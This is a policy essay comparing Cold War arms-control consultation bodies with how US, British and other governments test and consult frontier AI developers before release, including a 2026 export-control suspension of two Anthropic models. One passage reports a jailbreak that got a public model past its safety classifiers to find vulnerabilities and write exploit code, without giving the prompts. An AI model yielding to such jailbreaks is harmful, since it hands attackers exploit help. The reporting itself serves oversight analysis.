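Other factors helped consultation achieve this. Gorbachev wanted START I, and American officials had reportedly warned that they would struggle to conclude it, or to get it through the Senate, while the radar stood. The radar was also easier to give up because it had little military value, and the ABM Treaty plainly prohibited it. Even with these factors in the Americans' favour, the dispute lasted six years.

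A Russian missile drew a much milder response in 2007. START I prohibited the parties from adding warheads to an existing type of missile and required any new type to differ substantially from the old ones. Russia wanted to put several warheads on its single-warhead Topol-M, so it flight-tested a multiple-warhead version, named it the RS-24 and declared it a new type, although the two missiles were essentially identical.

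The United States could have called this a militarily significant violation, since it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that Russia could not otherwise have kept on land-based missiles, but it apparently chose not to. START I's commission worked out how inspectors could tell the two missiles apart. Russia would mark the RS-24's launcher with paint and attach a red box to the front of the missile's container.

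Consultation kept inspections running smoothly, and Podvig and Woolf count the episode as a success, but the commission was adapting the paperwork to a weapon that Russia had already decided to build. Officials later claimed a good record for START I, and in 2010 the American negotiator Rose Gottemoeller said that no dispute under the treaty had ever risen to the level of an alleged violation (The Moscow Times, 2010). This is partly because the United States decided not to allege a violation over the RS-24.

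### Testing interceptors while negotiating about them

Between 1993 and 1997 the SCC dealt with a class of new weapons. The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range strategic missiles but not theatre defences, which protect troops and allies from shorter-range ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that the treaty drew no precise line between the two. The United States opened the talks because it was developing theatre systems powerful enough to make the lack of a clear line a problem. It negotiated with Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had joined the SCC's work in 1993 as successors to the Soviet Union, according to the Acronym Institute.

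American development continued during the negotiations. The most contentious system was THAAD, an interceptor that the army began developing in 1992 to hit missiles high in the atmosphere or just above it. THAAD first flew in April 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), and first tried to intercept a target that December. That attempt and the next five, which ran until 1999, all failed (the Service's *The Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) System* lists them). Technical problems delayed the programme far more visibly than the negotiations did.

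The negotiators dealt with slower interceptors first. Those flying at up to 3 kilometres per second would count as theatre defences, provided nobody tested them against target missiles flying faster than 5 kilometres per second or farther than 3,500 kilometres. The same limits on targets applied to faster interceptors, but each country would judge for itself whether such a system complied with the treaty. Cerniello's *SCC Parties Clear Final Hurdle For ABM-TMD 'Demarcation' Accords* dates the end of the harder talks on faster interceptors to 21 August 1997. The five countries signed the whole package in New York on 26 September, according to the Arms Control Association's *SCC Parties Sign Agreements On Mulitlateralization, TMD Systems*.

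Under the package, the countries would tell one another each year about their plans for theatre defences. If a change in one country's plans caused concern, they would consult in the SCC, under a text that NTI reproduces. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin had endorsed this approach in a March 1997 statement, printed in the White House's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997). The arrangement would have let a government ask about an interceptor that was planned but not yet built. For frontier AI, the nearest equivalent would be a developer disclosing its training plans long before there was a model to test.

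Nobody found out how well the scheme would work. Russia approved the agreements in 2000, but the US Senate never did, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Clinton administration said the deal would not impede any American theatre system, while critics worried that the United States would hold back its own designs to avoid trouble. If the administration was right, Russia spent nearly four years negotiating about weapons it could not slow down. Russia would still have gained limits on testing and a yearly look at American plans, and it may reasonably have preferred that to having no agreement.

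### Russia's new weapons under New START

In March 2018 President Putin publicly presented several new strategic weapons. They included Sarmat, a large silo-based missile; Avangard, a boost-glide weapon; Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone; and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. They raised the question of which new weapons New START's definitions covered.

Sarmat fitted easily under New START because it was a new type of intercontinental ballistic missile. Gliders are harder to classify, but Russia mounted Avangard on the SS-19, an existing intercontinental missile that counted under the treaty whatever it carried. The SCC had argued about the same missile in 1975. Russian officials accepted that both Sarmat and Avangard would count, according to the Congressional Research Service. Russia showed Avangard to American inspectors in November 2019 and reportedly began deploying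 it the following month.

Consultation may have had little to do with this, because the treaty's definitions already covered the missiles and its rules already required an exhibition. Article V's right to raise a "new kind" of weapon mattered more for Poseidon, a drone submarine, and Burevestnik, a ground-launched cruise missile, because neither is a ballistic missile or a bomber. Russia claimed on this basis that some of the new weapons fell outside the treaty.

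In May 2019 Andrea Thompson, a US under secretary of state, said that experts from the two countries had begun to discuss the new systems, but she did not say whether they were meeting in the BCC. Because the BCC's discussions were confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the United States ever formally invoked Article V, what Russia replied, or whether the Americans learned anything useful about the weapons.

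The public positions suggest why no agreement followed. In March 2019 Russia's ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, said that Russia was not interested in expanding New START to cover new kinds of weapon. He said that if the United States wanted a new treaty covering them, Russia would want to discuss missile defences and long-range conventional weapons in return. The United States had spent decades protecting its freedom to build both.

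New START would expire in February 2021 unless both sides extended it, and American experts disagreed about what to do. Some wanted to extend it first and use the extra time to talk about the new weapons. Others thought this would give up the best leverage, and wanted Russia to agree to count the weapons before getting an extension. President Biden extended the treaty for five years without new conditions. This preserved the caps and the BCC but left Poseidon and Burevestnik outside the limits.

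In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped American inspections of its nuclear sites, and in November it called off a meeting in Cairo about resuming them. On 21 February 2023, Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. His government promised to respect the numerical limits and to keep giving notice of missile test launches, but it would not meet in the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC). According to NTI, the United States responded by withholding its own data and inspections. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, ending the right to raise new kinds of weapons under it.

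Russia abandoned the talks but kept, or at least promised to keep, the caps. A government that wants a durable channel for AI might therefore hesitate to make it part of a larger bargain, where a dispute about something else can close it. But a larger bargain often gives the other side a reason to answer.

### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It had its own consultative body, the Special Verification Commission, where the parties could raise questions about compliance, but the commission played little part in the dispute that ended the treaty.

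The United States came to believe that Russia had tested a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, at a range prohibited by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It raised the matter in diplomatic meetings in 2013 and made the accusation public in 2014. The treaty's Special Verification Commission did not formally meet to exchange technical details until late 2016. Russia consistently denied the violation and made its own complaints, including that American land-based missile defence launchers could fire cruise missiles. In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, after Russia had deployed the missile.

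The technical dispute was about two sets of tests. American officials believed that Russia had fired the 9M729 to a long range from a fixed launcher, and later to shorter ranges from a mobile one. The treaty let countries test sea-launched and air-launched missiles from fixed launchers on land, but it did not let them then put the same missile on a mobile ground launcher. Russia apparently replied that the long-range tests had used a different missile. To prove its case, the United States needed to show that both sets of tests had used the same one.

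The United States seems to have had good evidence of a Russian violation, which it shared with some NATO allies but never released to Russia or the public. It did not publicly name the missile until late 2017. Russian officials could almost certainly work out which missile the Americans meant, as Podvig and Woolf note, but the secrecy let them go on saying they had nothing to respond to. The Obama administration also wanted Russia to admit a violation before the two sides discussed remedies, and the Russian leadership refused.

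Better procedure might not have saved the treaty. Its inspections had ended in 2001, and it defined a cruise missile's range only vaguely. Russia had complained about the treaty for years, and the Trump administration disliked it too. Still, the delay in using the commission did harm, because by the time the experts met, both governments had been repeating their positions in public for two years.

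AI evaluators could easily face a similar problem to the American officials. A government may learn of a dangerous capability from a secret source, or from a test it does not want anyone to copy. The developer can deny the capability if the government raises it without evidence, but sharing the evidence may lose the source or spread the method.

### Ukraine's requests in February 2022

The Vienna Document is a set of political commitments among the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. It deals with troops rather than new weapons, but unlike New START, it sets a deadline for a reply. Under Chapter III, a state worried about unusual military activity can ask for an explanation, and the other state must answer within 48 hours. If the answer does not satisfy the first state, it can ask for a meeting within another 48 hours.

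Ukraine used this procedure on 11 February 2022 to ask Russia to explain what its troops, well over 100,000 of them, were doing near Ukraine's borders. Russia did not explain. On 13 February Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, announced that Ukraine was taking the next step by requesting a meeting with Russia and the other participating states. Russia did not attend, and it invaded on 24 February.

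The deadline exposed Russia's silence within two days and gave other governments a common reference point. But it could not get an honest answer from a government that had probably already decided what to do. A procedure that relies on explanation can only clear up misunderstandings, and Ukraine already understood the build-up well enough.

### What the successes had in common

| Weapon or activity | Where and when raised | Stage | Reply | Outcome |
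|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet control silos | SCC, 1975 | Construction | Not for missiles | United States closed the question in 1977 |
| SS-19 missile | SCC, 1975 | Early deployment | No agreed size limit existed | SALT II took its size as the limit |
| SA-5 radar | SCC, 1975 | Testing | No prohibited tests | Activity stopped soon afterwards |
| Shemya radar | SCC, 1975 | Construction | Not a missile defence | In operation by 1977 |
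| Krasnoyarsk radar | SCC, 1983 | Construction | For tracking objects in space | Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it in 1989 |
| Theatre missile defences | SCC, 1993 | Development, then flight tests | Negotiation over speeds and targets | 1997 agreements that never took effect |
| RS-24 missile | START I commission, 2007 | First flight test | A new type | Agreed markings; Russia deployed it |
| Avangard | Expert talks by 2019, forum unknown | Close to deployment | Counts under New START | Shown to inspectors, then deployed |
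| Sarmat | Expert talks by 2019, forum unknown | Development | Counts under New START | Within the treaty's definitions |
| Poseidon and Burevestnik | Expert talks by 2019, forum unknown | Development | Outside the definitions | Never counted |
| 9M729 missile | Diplomatic talks, 2013; INF commission, 2016 | Tested, later deployed | Denial | INF Treaty ended in 2019 |
| Russian troops near Ukraine | Vienna Document, February 2022 | Build-up | No explanation | Invasion |

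The questions that went well usually concerned something both sides could see. Satellites could photograph a silo or a radar. At Krasnoyarsk, nobody disputed the radar's location or which way it faced, only its purpose, and that became easier to settle once outsiders had visited. With the 9M729 missile, the crucial fact was its range, which no photograph could show. An AI model's abilities are more like the missile's range than the radar's location, since nobody can judge them from outside a data centre.

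Both sides also wanted something from the relationship. In the 1970s each had complaints about the other, and each could expect better answers to its own questions if it answered the other's. The Soviet Union gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar when it wanted START I, and the United States gave up its silo shelters as the two countries completed SALT II. By 2018 neither Washington nor Moscow valued the INF Treaty enough to make a similar concession. Podvig and Woolf similarly treat political commitment to arms control as the main factor and good procedure as a help.

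Avangard and the SS-19 suggest that precise definitions help, as a clear one did with Avangard, but precision does not solve the problem on its own. Graybeal warned the senators in 1979 that a precise limit can invite the other side to design around it. He thought the United States was better placed to challenge suspicious tests because it had left some terms general. Governments can also agree to read detailed rules loosely, as the two did with START I's rules for new types of missile in the case of the RS-24.

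The United States and the Soviet Union also had plenty of time in their main cases. The silo question took about two years to settle in the SCC, the shelters about four, and the Krasnoyarsk radar six. These delays were tolerable because weapons take years to develop and deploy, and a few extra missiles or one more radar would not have changed the nuclear balance. Ukraine, by contrast, had 13 days. A developer may release a model only a few weeks after its final tests, so a commission that meets twice a year could easily miss the whole period.

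Even successful consultations changed little about the weapons themselves. The Soviet Union still deployed the SS-19, the United States still switched on the Shemya radar, and Russia still deployed the RS-24 and Avangard. The other side got an explanation, a way to count the weapon or a chance to inspect it. The only large system dismantled was the Krasnoyarsk radar, where the United States was enforcing a ban that already existed.

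## How does the United States consult developers before a release?

The United States consults AI developers mainly on a voluntary basis. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, a company may show the government a powerful model before releasing it, but the order gives no official the power to block the release. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export control law to force two of Anthropic's models offline, although government testers had examined the public model's safeguards before launch. Other developers now have to consider that episode when deciding whether to share a model early.

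### The order step by step

The White House order covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that excelled at designing pathogens but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. Section 3 gave three departments 60 days to build the scheme: the Treasury, the Department of War through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Commerce Department got only a consulting role, through the standards institute that houses CAISI. The order does not name CAISI, which was already testing frontier models.

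The scheme starts with a classified benchmarking process, in which the agencies test models' cyber abilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The wording could mean that the director determines only the threshold, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation objects that nobody outside the agencies could then catch a mistake.

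Because the threshold is secret, a company cannot tell whether its model crosses it. The framework lets the company ask, even while the model is still in development. A company that learns early that its model will probably cross the threshold can plan the launch around a review. But the order does not mention a matching right for officials to open a discussion about a model the company has not disclosed, whereas START I gave each country the right to open a discussion about the other's weapons.

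Breaking Defense (2026) reported that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's part of the scheme. This is true of the benchmarking, which the NSA must do whether or not any company volunteers. But the order doesn't require companies to hand over unreleased models, so if one refuses to cooperate, the NSA may not be able to test much until the model is launched.

The 30-day access window applies only to covered models. Under the order, the window is "up to" 30 days, so a company can offer a week. In return, the government must accept conditions on confidentiality, security and the company's intellectual property.

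The company and the government also choose together which partners get early access. The aim is to help defenders of critical infrastructure fix their systems first, but the executive order sets no criteria for choosing partners, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). Early access is commercially valuable, so a company left off the list has reason to complain. The Federation of American Scientists wants the standards institute to publish criteria and federally funded research centres to check the government's benchmarks, though it accepts that the extra check would take time and money.

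None of these steps requires officials and developers to discuss the test results. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and a developer that receives a worrying result has no duty to respond. The order provides pre-release access and an opportunity to talk, but it requires less of a developer than New START required of a country deploying a disputed weapon.

The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing applies only to "this section". It stops officials from finding a licensing power in Section 3, but Section 5 preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws. Under Section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer that thinks officials have broken the promise about licensing cannot sue based on the order alone.

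### From 90 days to 30

Observers expected Trump to sign an executive order on AI testing in May, but he cancelled the signing because he worried that the order would be too burdensome, according to the blogger thezvi in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. He then signed it with one change. The draft had asked developers for models 90 days before release, and the final order cut this to 30, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Mondaq describes the cut as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

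To give partners a model on 1 July, a company offering the draft's full window would have needed a version ready for officials by 2 April, two months earlier than under the final order. Officials would have had more time to test, but the April version might have been quite different from the finished model. With the final order's 30 days, they should see something close to the final product, but a company that learns of a serious problem in the fourth week has little time to fix it without delaying the launch.

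Shortening the window did not satisfy everyone. thezvi reports that, while the order looked dead, the policy analyst Dean Ball and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo both thought its particular regime was probably worse than nothing. OpenAI wanted stricter rules, and on the day of the signing it called for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* points to a business interest as well as a safety one, since compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies.

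### A framework for participants only

The order set a deadline of 1 August for the framework that turns these steps into a working procedure. An official told Axios that the administration met the deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The framework should set out how the government protects a model during its 30 days and which partners qualify for early access, but the official would not describe its contents.

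On 4 August, the White House explained its AI model evaluation framework to companies at a staff-level meeting. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who said that only companies in the process would get the details. The sources also said that the meeting had discussed open-source models, but did not say whether anyone had decided anything about them.

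Accounts differ on how widely the White House consulted developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials generally left out smaller and open-source developers. The accounts are compatible if officials consulted a few small companies but left out most. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) confirmed on 10 September that the framework had not been published, and it was still unpublished in October.

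The White House has a fair case for keeping part of the scheme secret. Publishing the benchmark would show attackers which abilities the NSA worries about and let developers train models to score just below the threshold. But the order classifies only the benchmarking process and the threshold. The official who spoke to Axios did not claim that the framework was classified, but said the government would not necessarily "broadcast" it.

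Keeping the procedure secret is harder to defend than keeping the tests secret. New START's commission also met in private, but it followed published rules. A start-up that thinks its next model may be dangerous cannot look up whom to contact, how soon officials must reply or what they may do with the model. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told his followers that the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

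### CAISI's agreements and its troubles

CAISI's agreements with developers are older than the order. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the May agreements a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. The agreements are not limited to models above the NSA's cyber threshold, so officials could use them to examine a dangerous biology model that the order would miss.

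The centre is poorly placed to use them. In April it fired a new director within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In November the head of its parent institute was still acting director. By then the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

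The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. If it split all of that evenly among the five developers with agreements, it would have $2 million for each and nothing left to test foreign or open-weight models. Testing methods are another constraint. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act. For example, a test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

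CAISI also used to publish its findings. In June, Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported a White House directive to the centre about its public assessments. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. Without them, outsiders have to rely on companies to report what the centre found. For example, Anthropic announced in June that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". A developer would be less likely to volunteer criticism as clear as this praise.

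Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The change could make it harder for developers to have purely technical conversations with evaluators, because a problem they admit may soon reach officials who can act against them.

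### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was the public version. Its classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers, blocked anything that looked like help with an attack.

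| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | Commerce Department restricts them; Anthropic suspends them for all users |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| 18 June | Members of the House of Representatives question the use of export law |
| 23 June | A company called Legion Legaltech sues the government |
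| 26 June | Government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

The letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm on a Friday. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, wherever they lived, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it cut off all users worldwide.

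### The legal instrument

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter under the Export Administration Regulations. With such a letter, the department privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule, as Lawfare explains. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

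Applying an export control to a chatbot was new. The letter cited a section of the 2018 Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes an export control expert as saying the department had never used this power before. Anthropic faced "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it disobeyed.

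It is doubtful that the law reaches that far. Under the regulations, releasing technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an "export." But someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer and never sees the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology was not a release.

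The department's best reply is that foreign companies could copy a model's abilities through distillation, which would make access look more like a transfer of the technology. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the regulations exclude a program's machine-readable code from the rule on releases inside the country, even though an engineer can partly reconstruct the original source code from it. Distillation is also a slow and imperfect way of copying, so it would be odd to treat it more strictly.

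The courts may never settle the question, because the government lifted the controls a week after the lawsuit. The department has therefore kept a power that no judge has ruled on, and any developer that ignored it would be taking a risk.

### The reason, and how access came back

The government gave two reasons. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Officials also told Anthropic that they knew of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick did not explain in the letter how the two reasons were linked, and the restrictions also covered citizens of friendly countries.

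CNN learned that the jailbreak came from Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Amazon's researchers had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration.

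These are Anthropic's own tests, and it had an interest in the results because it was trying to get its product back. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts publicly supported its position, and the government did not release any evidence against it. Anthropic said that at the time of the suspension, officials had described their evidence only verbally. The United States had also withheld its evidence about Russia's 9M729 missile, but Anthropic, unlike Russia, had to comply before arguing its case.

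The talks then moved quickly, with Anthropic's technical staff meeting officials almost every day. The company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests in ordinary coding. The government first allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to over 100 American companies and federal agencies, Fortune (2026) reported. Lutnick then lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks proactively, according to a letter described in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

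Anthropic also made new promises on the day the controls ended. They were voluntary, but Anthropic made them only after 18 days without its best product. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work with government testers, and quickly investigate serious jailbreaks and notify officials about them. These promises come closer to a duty to consult than anything in the executive order, because they commit the company to respond when a problem appears.

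### How voluntary the system is

Before June, a developer could apparently go ahead with a plan that the White House opposed. That spring, officials opposed Anthropic's plan to offer an early version of Mythos to another 70 organisations. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced that it was expanding access from roughly 50 organisations to 200. Either officials had changed their minds or Anthropic had acted despite their opposition.

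The June suspension was different because Anthropic had consulted the government before release, as the order's drafters wanted. American and British government testers had helped examine Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. One anonymous person close to the company, and so obviously sympathetic to it, told Reuters that the government had approved the release. If that is right, the approval lasted three days. Consulting the government did not prevent the suspension once officials received different information.

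The suspension did not violate the executive order, because the licence requirement came from export law, which Section 5 does not change. The order's language about licensing therefore protects developers less than it seems to. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that companies could come to feel they must accept the order's review windows and trusted partners, and the export letter gave companies a strong reason to accept them.

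OpenAI's behavior later that month fits this prediction. It agreed to the limited preview of GPT-5.6 but said it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". OpenAI may also have had its own safety reasons for a gradual launch, so its agreement does not prove that it was afraid. Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and there was no public sign that it had been pressured to do so.

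Officials describe the system inconsistently. The White House says it does not approve private companies' releases, but Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic said on the day of the suspension that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. It complained that officials had acted on thin evidence and under no known standard.

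The episode is weak evidence that a release has to stop before officials can get a problem fixed. Anthropic could have trained the same classifier while Fable 5 stayed online, and because it ran the model on its own servers, it could have applied the fix for everyone at once. But a company whose model was still online might not have met officials every day or accepted so many false alarms. If Amazon had found a worse problem, two weeks of open access could have done real damage.

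### The Super Intelligence Force and the White House Accord

By autumn the administration was adding new bodies instead of clarifying the existing ones. Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and appointed Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, to it. ("Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.) Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that these appointments frame model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of concerns such as privacy and civil rights.

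A developer with a worrying result can now take it to several government offices. The NSA decides whether its model is covered, CAISSI tests it, the Commerce Department can demand an export licence, and the Force has the president's attention. This makes it more likely that someone will listen. But as Anthropic found when fewer offices were involved, a company that satisfies one cannot assume that the others agree.

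Under the White House Accord, the voluntary pact that leading companies signed in September, concerns go mostly to the companies. By 31 December 2026 the signatories are to announce how they will monitor their models' alignment and keep them from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance, CNA reported. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX attended the December meeting that set these dates.

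These controls could produce useful warnings, and an auditor inside a company may notice a new capability sooner than an official outside it. But by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what role is left for government testing if companies build their own evaluation systems and hire their own evaluators. One possible role is checking the auditors' findings before a release, though officials would need to see them in time.

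### California and New York

State laws involve less consultation but have more legal force. California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Because a company can publish the report and the model together, officials may learn of a new capability only when the public does.

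These larger developers must also publish their own safety frameworks and follow them. If a company releases a model without the safeguards its framework requires for that level of risk, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A fine of that size is a modest deterrent for a company earning billions, and the law does not create a licence that the state could refuse.

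New York's legislature came closer to a ban in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act much closer to California's law. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The office will be able to receive reports and ask questions, but not forbid a release.

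## What can Britain, the European Union and China ask before a release?

Britain can ask a developer for an unreleased model, but the developer may refuse. The European Union can demand information and, since August 2026, can order a model off its market, but developers don't need its permission to launch. China comes closest to having a veto. A company there must complete a filing with the internet regulator before it opens a chatbot to the public, and the regulator can delay the launch until it is satisfied. But Chinese officials mostly check what a chatbot says, so they could approve a model whose hacking skills would alarm British or EU officials.

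### British access by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Either side can start the conversation, but testing begins only when the developer hands over a model. No law specifies what the developer must disclose or how long before launch it must do so. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot compel a company to share anything, and that giving it that power would take legislation.

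The government has had chances to change this. In July 2025, when a parliamentary question raised giving AISI statutory powers, a minister said that most AI systems should face regulation "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces the exchange). Under that approach, a financial regulator might oversee a bank's use of AI, but nobody has authority over the underlying model before its release. In April 2026, another question recorded by Parallel Parliament raised independent safety assessments for systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. The government gave a similar answer and described AISI's job as building evidence about the risks.

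That evidence can be useful even though AISI can't stop a launch. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos model before release and found it substantially better at cyber offence than any model it had previously assessed. Within about a week of Anthropic announcing Mythos in April 2026, the UK government shared this finding with business leaders in an open letter, along with AISI's estimate that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. A company that read the letter could start fixing its systems before similar models became common.

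But early access doesn't guarantee a good measurement. AISI spent five months building a test called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours, the first time AISI used the test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The network had no human defenders and the model had none of its usual safeguards, so the result does not show that Astra could do the same to a well-guarded company. Still, AISI considered the result a minimum estimate of what the model could do. When a tester's hardest test is too easy for a model, the tester can tell the developer that a capability exists, but not how far it extends.

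Outsiders also struggle to check how well the arrangement works. When asked in a parliamentary question which developers had given AISI their latest models, the government declined to provide a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained to AISI's director that the committee's July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne's *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026)).

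### The access dispute of 2026

In June 2026 a government minister told the House of Lords that very few organisations had been able to examine Mythos and Fable ahead of their release, and that AISI was among them, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That privilege ended less than three months later.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests, although similar American organisations had received the model. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

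In a letter to Byrne about the gap, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so the institute had not lost access everywhere. Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reports that Anthropic announced it was coordinating with the American government to widen access to domestic and international partners. This suggests that the American government had some say in who got Mythos 5.1, though it does not prove that the government excluded AISI.

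On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them (CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg (story carried in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

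American officials explained that they wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. A senior official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra fits that claim if American testers had finished with the model first. The reasoning resembles that of Executive Order 14409, which lets Washington see certain models before other trusted partners do, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes.

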